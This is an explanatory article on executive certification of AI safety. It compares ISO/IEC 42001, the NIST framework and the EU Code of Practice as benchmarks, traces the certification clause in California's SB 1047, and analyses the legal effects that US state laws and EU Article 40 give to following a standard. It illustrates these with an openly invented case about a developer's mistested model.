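# Standards and codes of practice as benchmarks for executive certification of AI safety

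## What an executive would certify, and against what

Executive certification of AI safety is a legal duty, still largely at the proposal stage, for a named officer of an AI company to sign a statement about the company's AI. The officer faces personal consequences if the statement is false. Legislators have borrowed this requirement from fields such as corporate accounting, where officers already certify the accuracy of company reports. Having to sign gives one senior person a strong reason to ask questions before a model is released, and the signed statement gives a regulator a document to check against the facts afterwards.

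That comparison only works if the statement can be false. "Our AI is safe" does not qualify. It leaves open which harms count, how much risk is tolerable and what evidence would settle the matter, so two engineers could look at the same test results, disagree about the claim, and both be honest. The law has to supply the missing half of the sentence. One way is to point to a benchmark document: the standard, framework or code against which a court or regulator measures the certified claim. (The term has nothing to do with the benchmarks that researchers use to score a model's abilities.)

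### Three statements an officer could sign

An officer might certify that the company follows a named document: "Throughout 2026 the company met every requirement of the 2023 edition of standard X." A single unmet requirement, such as a missed yearly internal audit, makes this statement false, however well the company's models behave. An inspector can usually tell from records and interviews whether the statement is true, provided the document contains requirements and not just suggestions.

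A certificate can instead describe what the company did with a particular model: "Before releasing model M, our staff ran the tests listed in the annex on the release version, and the safety committee reviewed the results." The statement is false if staff skipped a test, ran it on an earlier version, or sent the committee the results after the launch. It remains true even if the tests were poor or the model later causes a disaster that none of them could have caught.

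Most of the public probably imagines a bolder claim, that the risk remaining after all precautions is below a stated level. This is much harder to disprove, because nobody can observe a probability directly. Suppose an officer certifies that the chance of a model causing a catastrophe in a given year is below one in a thousand. If the true chance is one in a hundred, ten times the certified limit, the year will still pass without a catastrophe 99 times out of 100. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 years of comparable operation without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the claim, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

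A drafter who still wants a risk statement has two options. The law can prescribe how to estimate the risk. The statement is then false if the company departed from the method or if the method gave a number above the limit, but the certificate depends on the quality of the method. Alternatively, the officer can certify a belief ("on the evidence in this file, I have concluded that the risk is below the limit"). That statement is false if the officer did not hold the belief, so testing it means finding out what the officer thought rather than how risky the system is.

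One of these statements can be true while another is false. A company can run an excellent management system and still release a dangerous model, and a company with no paperwork can release a harmless one. An executive who certifies that a model is safe therefore needs an argument beyond the company's compliance with the standard.

### Certificates, standards, frameworks and codes

A company officer signs an executive certification and answers personally for its content. It is easily confused with a conformity certificate, in which an outside body states that an organisation or product meets a standard. The outside body normally samples records and interviews staff before issuing its certificate, which covers a defined scope for a defined period. An officer may well rely on a conformity certificate as evidence within that scope, but still answers for the whole executive certification, including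 anything the conformity certificate doesn't cover.

The documents come in several kinds. A standard, in the strict sense, is a text that a recognised standards body adopts by consensus. If it contains requirements, conventionally marked by the word "shall", an outsider can check them one by one. A framework organises aims and suggested actions for users to choose from, so a company usually cannot fail it. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies agree to keep, often to show how they will meet a statutory duty. These labels are only a rough guide, so a drafter has to work out what a company would have to do to breach each sentence.

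Three documents are the obvious candidates for an AI safety certificate:

- **ISO/IEC 42001.** The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, meaning that it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its policies, roles, reviews and records, and it is meant for any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services.
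- **The AI Risk Management Framework.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issued version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST wrote it for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems.
- **The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.** Independent experts drafted it in a process that the European Commission's AI Office ran, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is for companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, and its Safety and Security chapter is for those whose models carry systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

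### California's Senate Bill 1047

California nearly enacted an executive certification requirement in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February, was aimed at models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. From June, the model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophic harms, such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. From the April drafts to the final text, it required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign an annual statement that the company had complied, though almost everything else about the clause changed.

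| Text (2024) | What the officer signed | What the company had to do with outside guidance | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Annual certification, without perjury wording | Implement guidance from NIST and a new state Frontier Model Division, industry best practices, and standards bodies' safety standards | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability |
| 16 April | Annual certification under penalty of perjury | Implement NIST and Division guidance and industry best practices | As before |
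| 5 June | As before | As before | "Reasonable assurance", short of certainty |
| 3 July | Certification under penalty of perjury, yearly and within 30 days of first release | Consider guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setters | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk |
| Final, late August | Statement of compliance without perjury wording, on the same timetable | Consider industry best practices and guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, NIST, a state agency and other standard-setters | Reasonable care |

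In its 16 April text, the California Legislature put the annual certification under penalty of perjury and kept the duty to "implement all covered guidance". That guidance included the safety practices of other companies with comparable models, and many of those practices were unpublished. No officer could have listed all of the guidance, let alone sworn that the company had implemented it. The June text kept both the oath and the duty.

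By 3 July the California Legislature had replaced "implement" with "consider". That removed the impossible oath, but it also meant this part of the certificate could hardly ever be false, because a company can consider a guideline by reading it, discussing it and recording why it will do something else.

The officer would have measured compliance mainly against a document that the company had written itself. Each developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol, and in the final text the California Legislature required its terms to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. This sensible requirement would have made one part of the certificate checkable, but it governed only how clearly a company wrote its promises. How demanding those promises were depended on the vaguer duty of reasonable care, which courts would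 have judged partly by comparing the protocol with those of other developers.

The final text also loosened what developers had to promise. In July, the protocol had to name the tests and the results that would be good enough, which amounts to a pass mark fixed before training. In August, a "testing procedure" was enough. Calvin (2024), writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing proceeds by trial and revision, and developers may not be able to specify the tests in advance. This is a fair reason for the change, but it means the officer would have certified a procedure rather than a result.

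The officer certified compliance with a whole section of the bill, not only with the protocol. That section prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The officer therefore made all three kinds of statement: that the company followed a document, that it tested the model, and that the remaining risk was acceptable. The bill did not quantify "unreasonable" or prescribe a method for doing so.

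Wiener and the bill's opponents disagreed about this uncertainty. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told two investment firms that perjury requires a knowing lie, and that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model do not count. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), one of the two, answered that officers would be swearing to inherently imprecise matters, such as the risk that a protocol might fail, and could be prosecuted for leaving out a remote but terrible possibility. Lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, and the certificate would no longer inform anyone. The firm added that no standardised metrics existed for assessing AI safety.

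Wiener had the stronger argument about prison, since an officer who honestly misjudges a risk has not lied about it. But this also means the oath would have caught very little. If honest misjudgement is no offence, and the law provides no measure for telling a sound judgement from a careless one, a prosecutor can succeed only by proving what the officer privately knew. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) offered some reassurance about measures in its June analysis, which found that the required risk assessments "broadly align with national and international guidelines". Broad alignment may satisfy a legislator, but it is too loose a standard for an executive who has to sign a certification.

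The August amendments ended the dispute by removing the oath. "Certifications" became "statements of compliance", which went to the Attorney General. An officer's name still appeared on them, but the bill itself attached few consequences to it. Calvin noted that the bill now created no new criminal liability and left false statements to existing law on filing false documents with a public agency. Civil penalties fell on the company, and only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, so a false statement that caused neither would not have led to one.

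Two features of the clause are worth reusing. First, the statement had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance: which materials the officer had read, what testing supported the conclusion, and which third parties the company had relied on. An investigator can check these facts. Second, the statement had to assess the risk that the company could follow its protocol fully and still fail to prevent a catastrophe, so the signer could not treat compliance as proof of safety.

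The legislature was less settled on outside review. The committee's June amendments would have required companies to obtain a conformity certificate from an accredited auditor, starting in 2028. The July text replaced the certificate with an annual audit report, and the final text moved the audits up to 2026. The report is more useful to an officer deciding whether to sign, because an auditor can list failures in it, while a certificate mostly records a pass.

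Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported his objection that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom also wrote that any framework must keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence, and pointed to federal guidance still in preparation. California's 2025 successor, Senate Bill 53, does not require an officer's certificate. It prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about their handling of catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators narrowed even this prohibition by exempting statements made reasonably and in good faith.

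### Doubts about the candidate documents

If California's law had named one of the three published documents, officers would have faced less of this vagueness. It is less clear that their signatures would have been worth more. The law would still have had to say whether following the document is only evidence of care, creates a presumption, or provides a full defence.

The most serious doubt is that these documents mostly describe process. They cover how a company should assign responsibility, assess risk, test and keep records, and a company can do all of that competently and still have a dangerous model. If so, conformity supports the first two kinds of statement but is little evidence for the third.

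A different worry is that AI companies took part in the work on all three documents, and they have an interest in benchmarks they already meet. Excluding them, however, would have meant losing knowledge about their systems that outsiders don't have. Senate Bill 1047 had a similar conflict of interest, since the developer wrote the protocol and its competitors' practices helped define reasonable care.

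Standards can also be out of date. Committees take years to agree on a text, while AI developers release new models every few months, so an officer may truthfully certify conformity with a document that was written without considering the risks of the model in question. The institutions that issue guidance can change too. The final version of Senate Bill 1047 directed developers to guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, but less than a year after the bill passed, the Commerce Department had renamed that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission.

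## Choosing the legal effect of following a standard

Once legislators have named a standard, they still have to decide what a company gains by following it. Some laws offer no benefit and only require the company to report what it does. Others give the company evidence in its favour at trial, a presumption in its favour that its opponents must rebut, or immunity from damages. The choice determines who has to prove what after something goes wrong, and how much harm a weak standard can do.

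Legislators wrote most of these provisions for companies and none for officers who sign certifications, but they are the best available models for a certification law. Anyone borrowing from them should read the statutes themselves, because lawyers and officials often describe the protections as stronger than they are.

### Disclosing which standards the company uses

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Senate Bill 53) requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. When Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, the California Governor's Office (2025) announced that companies would have to describe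 how they had "incorporated" these standards. The legal duty is lighter, because a company that reports reviewing ISO/IEC 42001 and deciding against it has still described its approach.

New York's version is a little stricter. Under Assembly Bill 9449, which rewrites the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must describe "in detail" how it handles incorporating the same kinds of guidance, and must comply with its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million, which legislators cut from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

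Disclosure itself gives the company no defence. The state has to prove that the description is missing, or that a statement in it is materially false or misleading. The company can answer that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. It needs both, so good faith alone does not protect a careless statement.

A disclosure rule can still turn a voluntary standard into a binding one. If a New York company writes in its framework that it will follow part of the NIST framework, and then doesn't, it has failed to comply with its own document. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise the company to promise as little as possible.

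### Evidence of reasonable care

Following a standard can help a company in court even if no statute mentions the standard. In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and either side can use industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, cites a South Carolina appeals court that called such evidence "often highly probative". A federal court in Florida admitted advisory guidelines as relevant, "while not conclusive".

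The injured person can answer that the standard did not address the danger, that a careful company would have done more, or that this company did not really follow it. An injured person can also use a standard as evidence against a company that ignored it while its competitors followed it.

In strict product liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective or came without an adequate warning. Most states let the manufacturer point to industry standards in these cases too, but a minority don't. Courts considering punitive damages also tend to treat conformity as a sign of good faith. Fryc lists exceptions in which a manufacturer had followed industry standards but had resisted safer designs for economic reasons, had known of a remaining risk and given no warning, or had knowingly endangered people. These cases matter to an executive because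 meeting the standard did not excuse what the company knew.

Fryc concludes that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements". That may prove right, but the two decisions on the standard of care involved a school district and a cruise line, not AI. A court can also admit a guideline as evidence without requiring anyone to follow it.

### An affirmative defence

With an affirmative defence, once the other side proves a violation, the company can escape liability by proving the facts the legislature has listed. A summary that omits one of these facts can badly mislead a company.

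Texas shows how easily this happens. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of the state's business code that contains the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), took effect in January 2026. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Baker Botts, a law firm, lists substantial compliance with the NIST framework as one of the grounds on which a company may avoid liability. Fryc also describes a defence for companies that comply with it. Both leave out a condition: the defendant must have discovered the violation. The statute recognises four ways of doing so:

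- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave);
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant also substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk-management framework.

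NIST alignment therefore matters only to a company that finds its violation through internal review. A company that fully follows the Profile but never notices its own violation has no defence here, whereas a red team's discovery of the problem gives a company a defence even if it has never used the Profile. The Profile is a generative AI supplement to the main NIST framework, which would presumably qualify as another recognised framework.

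The Texas Legislature also did not specify who must prove the discovery, though a court would probably expect the defendant to, since the defendant has the records. It set no deadline for discovery, and this provision does not require the company to fix what it finds. A company might even argue that a notice from the attorney general counts as feedback from an "other person". Every defendant gets a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, with or without a framework, but most of the prohibitions depend on intent, so care will seldom be in dispute.

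A separate Texas provision is closer to certification. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and a company can prevent the lawsuit by curing the violation and stating in writing that it has done so. The company must support the statement with documents and make any policy changes needed to prevent further violations. If it breaches the statement, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000. Alignment with NIST does not affect whether the statement is true.

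Accounts of Colorado's 2024 act have been just as unreliable. Dorna Moini, who runs a legal technology company, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *In-House Counsel Must Rethink AI Playbook Before Regulators Do* (2026) that Colorado gave organisations a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for complying with a recognised framework. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have given a company that presumption for complying with the act itself and the attorney general's rules.

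The frameworks had two other roles in the act. A company that used high-risk AI needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and of factors such as the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. A company also had an affirmative defence if it discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The company had to prove all this, and it could use the defence only against the attorney general, not against anyone suing under other laws.

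None of this ever applied, because the governor signed a replacement weeks before the act's start date of 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST, ISO or any other named framework, so Colorado currently has no defence based on following one. The new act allows 60 days to cure violations, and compliance with it is no defence under any other law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

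The Colorado act's discovery condition is worth keeping in later laws. It gives a company a reason to search for its own failures, which an officer should want before signing a certification. But it suits violations that a company can still correct, and little can be corrected if the first sign of trouble is a catastrophe.

Other legislators have proposed dropping that condition. Fryc reports that bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability suits if they test their systems in line with "industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet that includes their red-teaming results. The same phrase caused problems in early drafts of Senate Bill 1047.

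### A rebuttable presumption

Under a presumption, the company proves that it followed the standard, and the court then accepts that it met the legal duty unless the other side disproves this. How much the other side must show varies between legal systems and even between statutes. Some presumptions disappear once the opponent produces credible evidence to the contrary, while others remain until the opponent has persuaded the court, so a drafter should specify which kind applies.

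The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026) dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. It contained two presumptions that are easy to confuse. A court would have presumed that a system met the bill's "related requirements" if it conformed to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. The court would also have presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with the requirements for developers. Companies would surely have tried to combine the two, arguing that conforming to a framework also raised a presumption of reasonable care, but the bill did not settle whether they could.

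The link between the frameworks and the bill's requirements was weak in any case. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations, so it is unclear how an AI system could conform to it. Almost any company could claim to conform to the NIST framework's suggestions. The bill also did not define "related". For example, it required developers to tell customers about a system's known limitations, but a company might follow a risk-management framework faithfully without doing that.

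An opponent could have defeated the presumption by showing that the company did not conform to the framework, that the framework was unrelated to the requirement in dispute, or that the company had broken the requirement anyway. Individuals could have sued under the bill, so courts would probably have had to consider these arguments many times. One amendment in the Washington State Legislature would have added the EU AI Act to the list of frameworks, although the Act is a law, not a risk-management framework. The bill died in February 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*WA HB2157*, 2026).

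### The presumption of conformity in Article 40

The EU has a more careful version of the same idea. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider whose high-risk system or general-purpose model meets a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. A standard acquires this effect only at the end of a long procedure, which Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe:

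1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, for a standard. Its request identifies the legal provisions that need support, sets target dates and indicates the type of document it expects.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the text through national delegations. The drafters label each clause as normative or informative, so that readers can tell which clauses count towards conformity.
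3. **Assessment.** An annex, known as Annex Z, maps the standard's requirements to specific provisions of the law. Independent consultants whom the Commission has appointed examine the mapping.
4. **Vote.** If the mapping is sound, the draft goes to the national standards bodies for comment and then for a formal vote.
5. **Citation.** The Commission publishes a reference to the adopted standard in the EU's Official Journal.

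The presumption begins when a standard is cited. Before that, a company can offer its compliance only as evidence, whether it follows ISO/IEC 42001 or a European text such as EN 18286, the standard on quality management for AI providers.

Even a cited standard creates a presumption only "to the extent that" it covers the relevant duty. Suppose a standard covers record-keeping and human oversight but not cybersecurity. A provider that meets every clause is presumed to comply on record-keeping and oversight, but must prove in some other way that its system is secure. The mapping in Annex Z shows which duties the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai want this mapping to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague one weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

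AI makes full coverage difficult. A general standard can require a company to measure its error rate but, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, it cannot set one acceptable rate for all sectors. A rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. A company may therefore follow the standard's method while its regulator still disputes whether the error rate was acceptable.

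In a dispute, the provider shows that it met the standard, usually with test reports and records. The authority must then show that the system breaks the legal requirement anyway, or that the standard did not cover that requirement. Bisconti and Galisai describe the presumption as shifting the burden of evidence without removing the duty to comply. The Commission can also withdraw its citation of a standard that proves inadequate.

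The wording of Washington's bill closely resembled Article 40, down to the phrase "or parts thereof". But the bill would have given legal effect to documents that nobody had mapped to its requirements. The European procedure is slow because people have to do this mapping before any company can rely on the standard. A legislature that grants a presumption without a similar check is trusting that the standard happens to fit its law.

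### Deemed compliance

The strongest option treats a single act, such as accepting a code, as compliance with the whole duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, Senate Bill 3444, would use this option to protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Such harm counts only if a frontier model caused or materially enabled it, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

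To earn this protection in the ordinary way, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill adds a shortcut for a developer that has produced a protocol in a substantially similar way. The law would treat that developer as compliant if it does either of two things:

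- It agrees to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which is the article on codes of practice.
- It makes an agreement that gives a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation and lets the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models.

The developer has to prove that it produced the protocol and made the agreement, and the injured person can defeat the shortcut by disproving either. It is much less clear what happens if the developer agreed to the European requirements and then ignored them, because the bill makes protection depend on agreeing to be bound, not on complying. Victims would argue that a company that disregards its commitments never truly agreed to them, but the legislature should settle such an important question itself rather than leave it to a court.

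It is also unclear whether a reckless developer that takes the shortcut stays liable. A developer that takes it counts as having complied with the whole subsection that contains the ordinary conditions. The natural reading is that this replaces only the duties to publish and follow documents, and that a reckless developer stays liable, but a defence lawyer could use the wording to argue otherwise.

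The shortcut would give the Code of Practice more force in Illinois than it has in Europe, where following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but creates no presumption of conformity.

The Illinois bill requires a certification only from developers that make the federal agreement. They must attest to the attorney general that the agreement meets the bill's terms, and it would be a violation to make a materially false or misleading statement in the certification or omit a material fact. Anyone with the agreement can easily check this claim against the statute, but the claim concerns the terms of a contract, not the safety of a model. The bill does not require a named officer to sign, and it sets no penalty for a false certification. Anyone relying on these terms would need to check the legislative record for amendments and for whether the bill passed.

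Deemed compliance can be stricter than this. The New York State Legislature uses it for one narrow duty, the reporting of critical safety incidents. A state office may designate federal rules or guidance that are equivalent to New York's reporting requirements or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow those instead counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets them, and any failure to meet them violates New York law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

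### One release under six rules

An invented case shows how much depends on the choice of legal effect. Halden AI aligns its risk management with a framework named in the law. In March it releases a model called Tern, and its chief executive, Ruth Amadi, signs a certificate: "Halden followed the framework throughout the past year. Before releasing Tern, our staff ran every test listed in the annex on the release version."

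In June, criminals use Tern to shut down a hospital network, and patients die. Investigators find that staff ran the cyberattack tests in January, on an earlier version. Later training had made Tern much better at hacking. The framework doesn't specify which version to test, so Halden did follow it.

Now suppose that the law requires reasonable care before a release, and that legislators had attached each legal effect to that duty. (The real provisions in Texas and Washington concern other duties.)

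| Legal effect | What happens to Halden |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Halden told the truth about using the framework, but this gives it no protection against the victims' claims. If its published framework promised tests on the release version, the state can also penalise it for breaking that promise. |
| Evidence of reasonable care | The victims have to prove carelessness. Halden relies on the framework, the victims rely on the test log, and the court weighs both. |
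| Affirmative defence | Halden did not find the mistake through internal review, so its alignment does not help. If it had found the mistake in April, it could have used the Texas defence. Colorado's 2024 act would also have required a cure. |
| Rebuttable presumption | Halden proves its alignment and the court presumes reasonable care. The victims must use the test log to overcome the presumption. |
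| Presumption of conformity | The framework does not cover testing of the release version, so Halden has no presumption on that point and must prove its care in some other way. |
| Deemed compliance | If Halden agreed to be bound by the named code, the victims lose unless they can prove intent or recklessness, and perhaps even then. |

The test log is the most informative document in the case, but under deemed compliance it matters only as possible proof of recklessness. That is a lot to give up for the certainty such a rule offers companies.

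### The charge against the chief executive

A prosecutor now charges Amadi with knowingly signing a false certificate. The prosecutor has to prove that something in the certificate was false and that Amadi knew it. Neither depends on whether Halden took reasonable care.

The claim about the framework is true, but the log proves that the claim about the tests is false. It would still be false if the victims had already lost their lawsuit because they could not overcome a presumption that Halden took reasonable care. Staff did not run the cyberattack tests on the release version, and Amadi certified that they did. Conversely, if staff had run every listed test on the right version, the certificate would have been true even if a court later found that the list was far too short for a careful company.

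The prosecutor must separately prove that Amadi knew the certificate was false. If an engineer emailed Amadi in February to warn that the cyberattack tests were out of date, and Amadi read the email, the prosecutor has a strong case. If the head of testing instead assured Amadi that everything was complete, the certificate is still false, but Amadi did not lie. Halden's alignment with the framework is the same in both cases, so a court cannot use it to determine which one happened.

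Alignment with the standard may still be useful evidence for either side. Amadi's lawyers will argue that a well-run system gave her good reason to trust what staff told her. The prosecutor will reply that in a company with clear reporting lines, a warning like that would have reached the chief executive.

Legislators have usually confined these presumptions to civil cases. Washington's presumption of reasonable care would have applied in civil actions against a developer or deployer, and Colorado's only when the attorney general enforced the act. Under that wording, Amadi could not have invoked either presumption. American legislators also cannot simply presume that a signer knew a statement was false, because the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

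A civil penalty could reach cases that the criminal charge would miss. New York's ban on false statements by companies makes an exception only for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators could apply the same rule to officers. If Amadi had signed without asking when staff ran the tests, she might well fall outside the exception, even though nobody could show that she lied.

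The legal effect of the standard does matter if the certificate states a legal conclusion. Suppose Amadi had signed "Halden complied with its duty of reasonable care", much as Senate Bill 1047 would have required officers to certify compliance with a section of the law. If another provision deems Halden compliant because it accepted a code, her lawyers can argue that the statement is true whatever staff did with Tern. Hardly any evidence about the model could then disprove the certificate.

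A drafter can prevent this by having officers certify facts, such as which tests staff ran on which version, and by adding a sentence to any presumption: "Conformity with the standard does not establish that a statement in a certificate is true or what the signer knew." A rebuttable presumption that the company met its own duty is defensible where a public body has checked, clause by clause, that the standard covers that duty. Without that check, the law should treat conformity as evidence of care and let the court decide how much weight to give it.

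## Certifying against ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

An officer who must certify how a company manages AI can now choose between two management standards, the international ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and EN 18286:2026. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 to support one part of the EU AI Act.

An auditor certifying against ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether the organisation manages AI in a planned and documented way, within risk limits it has set for itself. Under EN 18286, the auditor checks whether the organisation's procedures keep each of its AI systems within the law. Neither standard limits how dangerous an AI model may be.

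### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same layout as ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify the circumstances and people that affect its AI work, and define what the management system covers | No written scope |
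| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Nobody has authority over the system |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess and treat risks, and plan how to assess effects on people and society | No criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | No evidence that the testers were qualified |
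| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and reassess risks at set intervals and after significant changes | A major model update without a new risk assessment |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | A missed internal audit |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving the system | An audit finding that nobody followed up |

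Annex A adds 38 controls, which are specific safeguards such as keeping event logs, recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. A company doesn't have to adopt all 38. It decides which ones apply as follows:

1. It assesses its AI risks against its own criteria.
2. It decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. It can design some of these itself.
3. It compares its choice with Annex A, to make sure that it hasn't overlooked a necessary control.
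4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls.
5. Management approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risks.

Two companies can therefore meet the same standard with quite different safeguards. An auditor can reject a poorly justified exclusion, such as a company that trains its own models dismissing the data controls as irrelevant. But an auditor will find it difficult to overturn a plausible exclusion that the company's own risk assessment supports. Anyone judging an officer's claim of conformity needs to see the statement of applicability, which companies seldom publish.

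### The company sets its own risk limits

Clause 6 requires a company to have criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't supply the criteria. Suppose two companies, Ashdown and Birch, sell software that screens job applications, and each product wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified applicants. Ashdown has set its limit for this error at 10 per cent, and Birch at 5 per cent. Birch has to act to address the risk, while Ashdown can accept it. An officer at Ashdown could therefore truthfully certify conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 without any improvement to the product.

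Ashdown still decides what risks to tolerate, but the standard requires it to assess the consequences of its systems for individuals, groups and society, and to take the results into account in its risk assessment. If Ashdown wrote that wrongly rejected applicants could lose their livelihoods, and then accepted the error rate without giving a reason, that record would help anyone suing the company.

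A legislature that wants to use ISO/IEC 42001 can close part of this gap by putting risk limits in the law. If it cannot agree on any, it can at least require the officer to attach the company's criteria to the certificate, so readers know which limits the company applied.

### From scope statement to surveillance visit

Certification is optional. A company that wants a conformity certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body and agrees a scope with it.

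Suppose Halden AI, the fictional developer of the Tern model, proposes this scope: "The AI management system for the development and operation of Halden's business interface, in accordance with version 3 of the statement of applicability." This scope leaves out Halden's consumer app and experimental models, and probably its staff's use of unreleased models. It is unclear whether developing the interface includes training Tern. Halden should settle this before the audit, because an officer who later certifies conformity "for Tern" may be including work that the audit did not examine.

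The audit has two stages. The auditors first read Halden's documents and decide whether the company is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether staff follow the documents. For example, they might choose five model updates and ask for the risk assessment behind each one. If staff skipped the assessment for an update outside that sample, the auditors could easily miss it.

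Halden must correct any major failure before it receives a certificate. For a minor one, the certification body can usually issue the certificate once it has accepted a plan to correct the failure. A company can therefore hold a valid conformity certificate while failing to meet a requirement of the standard. An officer who relies on that certificate to sign "we met every requirement" would be making a false statement, and the auditors' report might prove it, so officers should read the full report before signing.

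A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewal. Halden could release several models between visits.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets additional requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, but none for the AI companies they audit. These requirements include what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs.

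Accreditation is voluntary in many markets, so an unaccredited firm can sell an impressive-looking certificate. A law that gives weight to conformity certificates should accept only those from certification bodies whose accreditation specifically covers ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation doesn't remove the conflict of interest created when a company pays its auditor, but it does mean someone else inspects the auditor's work.

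Real scopes can be narrow too. When Amazon Web Services announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, it listed only four of Amazon's AI products: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock also gives customers access to models from other developers, and a certificate for Amazon's management of the service is not evidence of how those developers trained or tested their models. Anthropic, which trains frontier models, announced a certificate for its own AI management system in January 2025. To find out whether it covers a particular model, or research before a model's release, a regulator should ask for the certificate and its scope rather than rely on the announcement.

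### Why the EU did not use ISO/IEC 42001

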